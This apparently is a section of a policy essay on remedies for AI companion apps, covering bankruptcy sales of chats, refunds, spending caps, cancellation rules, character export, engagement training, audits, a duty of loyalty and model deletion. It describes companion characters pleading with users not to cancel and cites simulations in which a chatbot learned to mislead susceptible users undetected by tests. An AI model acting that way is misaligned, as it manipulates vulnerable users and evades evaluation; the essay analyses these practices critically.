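The states appear to have won a concession. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. It also denies that it is selling to a data buyer, saying the chats are being transferred so that people can keep their characters.

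The exclusion has gaps. A 15-year-old who entered a false birthdate has an adult account. A 19-year-old's account may hold three years of chats from childhood, and the states argue that those chats deserve protection too. The sale also includes the AI models, along with anything they learned from minors.

Strict privacy rules could separate adults from companions they are attached to. If a bankruptcy court let a companion app transfer chats to a buyer only with each user's consent, anyone who missed the request would lose their companion. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, it opposed a similar demand, arguing that it was impractical with 13 million customers, according to ABI. The court approved the company's sale, and several states agreed not to oppose it in return for safeguards that included a permanent right to delete data.

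A companion app could ask its users what to do with their chats more easily than 23andMe could ask its customers about their data, because a 23andMe customer might not log in for years, while an attached user will open the app within a day. The company could show a single screen, which should not include any companion character, offering to move the chats, delete them or download a copy. It could keep inactive accounts sealed until their owners return.

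### What bankruptcy does to refunds and damages

A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Governments can continue cases that enforce laws protecting the public, so Kentucky can still ask for an order to change the product. But if the state wins a financial penalty, it has to seek payment through the bankruptcy court.

In bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the collateral's value, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts. Ordinary claims for refunds and damages share whatever remains. If, to use invented figures, $15 million remained for $60 million in ordinary claims, each creditor would get 25 cents on the dollar. A subscriber with $60 in wrongful charges would receive $15, and a family with a $5 million judgment would receive $1.25 million. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, penalties meant to punish usually come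 after ordinary claims and often go unpaid.

US bankruptcy law gives each consumer priority for up to $3,800 paid in advance for services they never received. Someone who bought an annual plan shortly before an app closed might benefit. It wouldn't help someone who received the service but stayed subscribed because of a manipulative message. Users may also have to file a claim by a deadline, and few will do that to recover $10.

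A company that buys a companion app out of bankruptcy usually isn't liable for the seller's past misconduct. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI's maker says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. A user who was wrongly charged in 2025 would then have a claim on the sale proceeds but generally none against the new owner. The new owner must obey the law from its first day, but the seller's past misconduct doesn't lower its profits, except through conditions the judge writes into the sale.

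Other defendants may still be able to pay. Google joined the settlements with families, and Kentucky's lawsuit names both founders personally. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits only against the bankrupt company, so Kentucky can keep pursuing the founders. But few companion apps have a company like Google behind them. A refund order against a developer as small as Seewa AI's would be worth little even without a bankruptcy.

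## Which remedies would change what companion apps optimize

Refunds and damages come after the harm, and a small or bankrupt company may never pay them. Other remedies apply earlier, to the company's revenue, the model's training, the conversation, the payment screen or the process of leaving the app. Some of these would save users money without reducing the company's incentive to increase attachment.

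A spending cap can change what a companion app optimizes if the cap is low enough. In the invented example used earlier, a company that sells only items earns most from its most attached users, who each buy $30 worth a month and cost $3 in computing. If a law capped purchases at $10 a month, those users would each save $20, but the company would still make $7 from each of them. It would make only $5.50 from each slightly less attached user, who buys $8 worth and costs $2.50, so it would still aim for the highest level of attachment. Only a cap below $8.50 would change that, because the most attached users' extra purchases would no longer cover their extra computing costs.

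| Remedy and where it acts | What an enforcer must prove | Who could enforce it | Easiest way around it | Cost to users who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the character is software (conversation) | The notice was missing | State attorneys general, in some states users | A notice that people stop seeing | Interrupted stories |
| Ban on random draws (revenue) | Chance decides what the buyer gets | Consumer agencies, app stores | The same card at a high fixed price | Loss of a game some enjoy |
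| Spending cap (revenue) | Charges above the cap | Consumer agencies with payment records | Second accounts | Fewer purchases they would be glad of |
| Time limit (conversation) | Sessions above the limit | Consumer agencies with server records | Another app | Nobody to talk to on a bad night |
| One-step cancellation, no pleading (exit) | What the screens show | FTC, states, European authorities | Pleading in the chat beforehand | Almost none |
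| Refunds and penalties (afterward) | A violation and, for refunds, a loss | The same, in some states users | Bankruptcy, a new company name | Little, unless the app closes |
| Export of the character (exit) | The export is missing or unusable | Consumer and data protection authorities | Files that no rival can read | Risk of leaks |
| Limits on engagement training (training) | What the company rewarded | Authorities with access to internal records | Annotators who guess what engages users | Slower improvement |
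| Audits of model releases (training) | Missing or false records | Auditors, backed by an authority | Tests kept off the record | Higher prices, fewer small apps |
| Duty of loyalty (all stages) | The company put its own gain first | Agencies, courts | Not measuring users' welfare | Colder characters, more monitoring |
| Model deletion (training) | Unlawful data went into the model | FTC, data protection authorities | A new model that imitates the old one | A companion that changes overnight |

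### Notices, limits and default settings

**Notices** that the character is software are the most common remedy. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that every state companion law so far requires them, some every three hours for all users and others every hour for minors. Compliance is easy to check, but the notices give a company no reason to change its goals. The AI Accountability Lab studied five apps and found a single unchanging notice, shown at sign-up and at the bottom of the chat screen. The lab expects users to stop noticing it and suggests pop-ups triggered by time or by heavy messaging.

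**Random draws** would face new limits under the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s, make sellers disclose the odds and let adults switch loot boxes off. A separate article would ban conduct that undermines compliance. That might cover a thinly disguised draw, but probably not selling the same card at a fixed price of $50, which involves no chance. Since draws bring Talkie and Xingye so little revenue, even a complete ban would barely affect what their maker optimizes.

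**Time limits** would cut the income of an ad-funded app but save a subscription app money on computing. Sam Geisler, a lawyer who wants liability law to cover companion chatbots, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that nobody should be able to have a 24-hour chat. A default limit that parents can change seems reasonable for children, but a compulsory limit for adults could end a conversation when the user is in distress. A law could instead require apps to let users set their own limits, which cut use by 22 minutes a day in the phone experiment described earlier.

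The Digital Fairness Act would similarly require services to let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could foreseeably do so. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. That criticism is fair, since the people who most need to switch these features off may be the least likely to look for the setting.

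A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would bar companion products from rewarding users on an unpredictable schedule to prolong use, and from showing distress when a user wants to leave, unless an adult user has turned these features on. The setting would also produce useful evidence, because researchers could count how many adults choose to have a companion show distress when they leave.

### Cancellation and penalties

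A cancellation rule is easy to enforce because an inspector needs only a phone and a subscription to check whether an app complies. In the United States, the FTC has been setting the standard case by case since a court struck down its general rule. Holland & Knight's *FTC Steps Up Subscription Enforcement After "Click to Cancel" Rule Struck Down* lists Match.com, Chegg, Cleo AI and Amazon among the companies it has pursued. The EU's Digital Fairness Act would let users cancel online in a few clicks and require companies to send reminders before renewals.

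For companion apps, the rule should also keep the character off the cancellation page. A company could get around this by having the character ask "Are you thinking of leaving me?" in the chat the day before a user cancels, or by emailing "I miss you" the day after, so the rule should cover every message a company sends because a user has canceled or seems likely to. Users who want to say goodbye could still do so in the chat. Attachment would still help sell renewals, but the company could no longer use it while a user is deciding whether to cancel.

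The European proposal could also cover a companion's pleas in ordinary conversation. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal would write into law the principle that continuing to use a service is a decision consumer law protects. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to every trader with an online interface, so a private chat with a single companion would no longer fall outside it. The test for vulnerability would include a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not. The Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

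Penalties deter a company only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. In the earlier example, a plea on the cancellation page brought in $180,000. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $3.6 million. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Character.AI, the maximum would be about $3.8 million if it earned its peak monthly revenue all year, just above that threshold. For Seewa AI, with revenue of $100 a month, the maximum would be $72.

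Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* estimates that from 2016 to 2020 the FTC returned $11.2 billion to consumers under the refund power it lost in 2021. In Europe, the law clinic DIGILAW Clinique at SciencesPo and the consumer federation BEUC recommend lowering the burden of proof for people harmed by AI and making it easier for them to sue together. Group lawsuits would make sense for companion apps because each user may have lost only $60.

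### Taking the character to another app

Goutbeek proposes that companies let users move their data to a competitor and that they plan for what happens when a companion is discontinued. He argues mainly that both measures would ease users' grief, and adds that making it easier to switch would help competition.

Exports could also help people who keep putting off leaving. In the earlier example, a user who loses 20 points of welfare a month never leaves, because the 30 points of grief would come at once and the user counts later losses at only half. Suppose that taking the character along cuts the grief to 15 points. Leaving today then means a loss of 15 points, while leaving next month seems to mean a loss of 17.5 (half of the combined 35 points of lost welfare and grief), so the user leaves today. With these numbers, an export gets the user to leave if it reduces the grief below 20 points,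 the welfare lost in one more month.

The character's description, the stored facts and the chat history are all text, which another app could load in seconds. But the user can't take the model, and the same character may talk differently on a new one. Some Chinese users tried to rebuild their partners from chat histories after the closures of July 2026, but nobody has measured how often this works.

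A company could technically comply by exporting a file that no other app can read, or by leaving out the character's description because a film studio or another user owns the character. A standard file format would solve only the first problem. The file would also contain years of the user's secrets, and the new app might be worse than the old one.

European lawmakers are considering the opposite approach for children. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. It would stop chatbots from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except for safety. A child's companion would then have few memories to export and would be less able to form a bond.

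### Changing what the model learns

A more direct remedy would forbid companies from rewarding a model for keeping users talking. They could still use conversations to fix faults, such as characters that answer in the wrong language.

Defining what to ban is hard. If the law prohibited training on users' behavior, a company could instead reward replies that paid annotators find engaging, as Meta does. A ban on training meant to prolong use would cover this, but an authority would need to see the annotators' instructions and the reward formula to enforce it. The ban should also let companies use better signals, such as which replies users dislike. Chai's users came back more often when the company avoided replies they disliked than when it chose replies they were likely to answer.

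A company can also produce a clingy character without training on engagement, by building several versions and releasing the one with the longest sessions. If average session length varies across versions with a standard deviation of 5%, the top version of ten will typically have sessions nearly 8% longer than the mean. The company can then build ten more versions from that one and choose again.

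Audits should cover how a company chooses which version to release. An auditor would need the test results for every version, including the rejected ones, and the reason for each choice. The law could require at least one measure of benefit, such as asking a random sample of users a week later whether they were glad they had spent time on the app. Results for the heaviest users should appear separately, because an average can hide them.

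Legislators have started to consider such measures. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* sorts this year's American bills by features including independent audits, limits on optimizing for engagement and restrictions on training. The California Senate's *SB 1119* would require annual independent audits and let prosecutors and injured children sue over violations, according to an analysis of the bill. The EU KIDS Act would require companies to assess the risks of their chatbots before releasing them to minors. But Roeingh points out that the act does not expressly address training, even though training can produce the behavior the act is meant to prevent.

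Goutbeek suggests that independent groups could also test apps from the outside, as Euro NCAP does with cars. Euro NCAP has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997. It cannot ban a car, but after the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and its maker stopped producing it. Goutbeek also cites research that found that the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star ones.

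The approach may work less well for companion apps. A character may start to cling only after weeks of intimate conversation, so a test as short as a crash test could miss it. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to mislead the 2% of users who were susceptible, and standard tests did not detect the problem. Testers would therefore need accounts that the app already treats as belonging to lonely or dependent people. Attached users may also ignore a bad rating, though parents and app stores might not.

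### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from putting its own interests ahead of its users'. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to the people they serve. Goutbeek proposes a duty of care instead, which would apply wherever people use an AI system for emotional support, however the company markets it. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from children's advocates, similarly sets design requirements for features likely to cause compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors.

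A company might satisfy a general duty of care by adding a crisis hotline while still training its model for the longest possible conversations. A duty of loyalty would also apply to the training goal. Suppose a test shows that one greeting sells more subscriptions, but a second greeting leaves clearly more users glad they used the app. A company with a duty of loyalty would have to choose the second. It could still charge for its service, and it wouldn't have to give users everything they ask for.

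To prove a breach, an enforcer would have to show that the company's interests conflicted with its users' and that the company favored its own. The best evidence would be the company's own test results, so the company would have a reason not to measure users' welfare at all. The duty would therefore need to come with a requirement to measure it.

A stricter version would require companies to detect and reduce emotional dependence. Companies would have to monitor people's most private conversations, and a character that turned cold once a user became attached might hurt them the way the Replika update did. Roeingh also doubts that companies can tell where attachment ends and dependency begins. For adults, a better test is whether the user, on reflection, would choose the relationship again. If a widower would, for example, loyalty means the company should not interfere with the relationship.

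### Deleting models

If a company trains a model on unlawfully obtained data, deleting only the data leaves the company with most of what it gained. The FTC's 2022 settlement with WW International therefore required the company to delete the algorithms too. The case was based on the allegation that the company had collected children's data without proper parental consent, not on whether the algorithms hurt anyone. Because the case settled, it didn't test whether a court would order the same remedy if a company objected.

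A companion app might tell adults that it trains on their chats, then use those chats to train a model that is very good at keeping people talking. An American agency would struggle to argue that the company had obtained the data unlawfully, no matter how harmful the model was. The case would be stronger if some users were children, if the company had promised to keep the chats private, or if it had quietly changed its policy and then trained on old conversations.

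European law could reach further, because a company that logs a conversation lawfully still needs a legal basis for training on it. The AI Accountability Lab found no clear and valid basis in the policies of the five apps it studied. Replika says in its policy that training is necessary to provide the service, which implies that users can't refuse. The lab doubts this is lawful, since Replika could talk to a user without training on what they say. If a data protection authority agreed, it could find the training unlawful even if the logging was lawful, and might then order the company to delete the resulting models.

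Such an order would have to specify which models it covers. A company that uses a reward model to choose among draft replies, as Chai did, could delete that model and keep the chatbot. At Meta, each chatbot learned partly from replies written by earlier ones, so the original data could still influence later chatbots after the model trained on it was deleted. A company could also start again from an open model, collect data lawfully and train for the same goal. The order would punish the company for collecting data unlawfully, but wouldn't reduce its incentive to train for engagement.

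Users would also suffer, because their companions would suddenly talk differently. A court could reduce the shock by letting the company run the old model, without further training, until a replacement was ready and users had received notice.

American deletion orders are most likely in cases about children. Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the FTC has become less interested in the use of personal data for training but still prioritizes protecting minors who use AI.

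### Children, adults and users who move elsewhere

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Three were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly include safeguards for minors, so it is important for companies to know which users are minors.

Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that a New York law signed on October 28 bars companies from offering twelve categories of "unsafe" features to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. This pushes companies to check ages, since the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Adults who would rather not prove their age won't have access to these features either.

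In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age checks and blanket bans don't work, and that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of rules. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards. Parental controls avoid some of the privacy problems of age checks, but they work only if parents know which apps and sites their children use.

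Strict rules can also push users to worse apps. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that after Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors, teenagers on Reddit pleaded for alternatives and small developers advertised to them. Dennis Colley, who runs the site HereHaven, said he was trying to profit from the exodus and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Luong said OpenCharacter got its first 10,000 users through Reddit comments and a few paid TikTok influencers. Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed only asked users to tick a box to prove their age.

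These accounts show that some users moved, but not how many. OpenCharacter grew to 100,000 users by Luong's count, less than 1% of Character.AI's monthly audience, and nobody has counted the teenagers who stopped. The numbers matter because a ban can reduce harm even if some people get around it. If one in five banned teenagers moves to another site and the rest stop, total harm falls unless the new site is at least five times as dangerous as the old one, which is possible if it runs models without safety training.

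Age checks, time limits and bans on romance are much more likely to drive users to obscure sites than easier cancellation or prices shown in dollars are, since those changes take away nothing users want. Teenagers left Character.AI because they lost something they wanted.

Exempting small companies makes the problem worse. The EU KIDS Act would excuse small firms from monitoring their chatbots after release, although the Bureau found displaced teenagers on small sites. Audits may be too expensive for a developer who earns $100 a month, but a ban on chatbots begging children to stay costs little to follow and could apply to everyone. Many small sites run in a web browser, where app stores have no control over them, so enforcement may have to go through payment companies.

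### Changing how companies earn money

**A ban on advertising** would remove companies' clearest reason to prolong free conversations. But in the invented example with cheap computing, replacing ads with a flat subscription lowered the most profitable level of attachment by only one step, to the level at which the app neither helped nor harmed users.

Goutbeek argues that a subscription company's ideal customer gets the most value from the least use. But the ideal customer may also be someone who gets little value and can't bear to cancel, so a ban would improve companies' incentives without fully aligning them with customers' interests. It would also eliminate the source of 60% of Talkie and Xingye's 2025 revenue and nearly half of Character.AI's, and people who can't afford a subscription might lose their companions.

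Goutbeek replies that AI therapy with real medical benefits should go through the health system, and that losing free access to a tool that doesn't work is no great injustice. This overlooks people who talk to chatbots for enjoyment rather than treatment. His fallback proposal, a ban on paid influence inside the chatbot's replies, would take much less away from users. He notes that no major provider sells such influence yet, so few companies would have a reason to fight the ban.

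**Pricing by use** could make incentives worse. If a company charged 10 cents an hour and spent 5 cents on computing, it would profit from every extra hour and lose its main reason to limit conversation. Ten cents an hour would also give users little reason to stop. In the phone experiment, $2.50 an hour cut use by nearly an hour a day. At that price, talking to a character for two hours every night would cost $150 a month, and the loneliest users might pay the most.

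**A non-profit provider** would have no shareholders, but it would still need money. At Character.AI's computing cost of 58 cents a month per active user, serving a million people would cost about $7 million a year before salaries. A charity or public health service could afford that. The provider might still optimize engagement, since the number of active users is easy to show donors. A funder could instead pay according to how many users say, six months later, that they are glad they used the app. The provider would then have a reason to recruit people who were likely to say so, so the funder would also have to choose who gets access.
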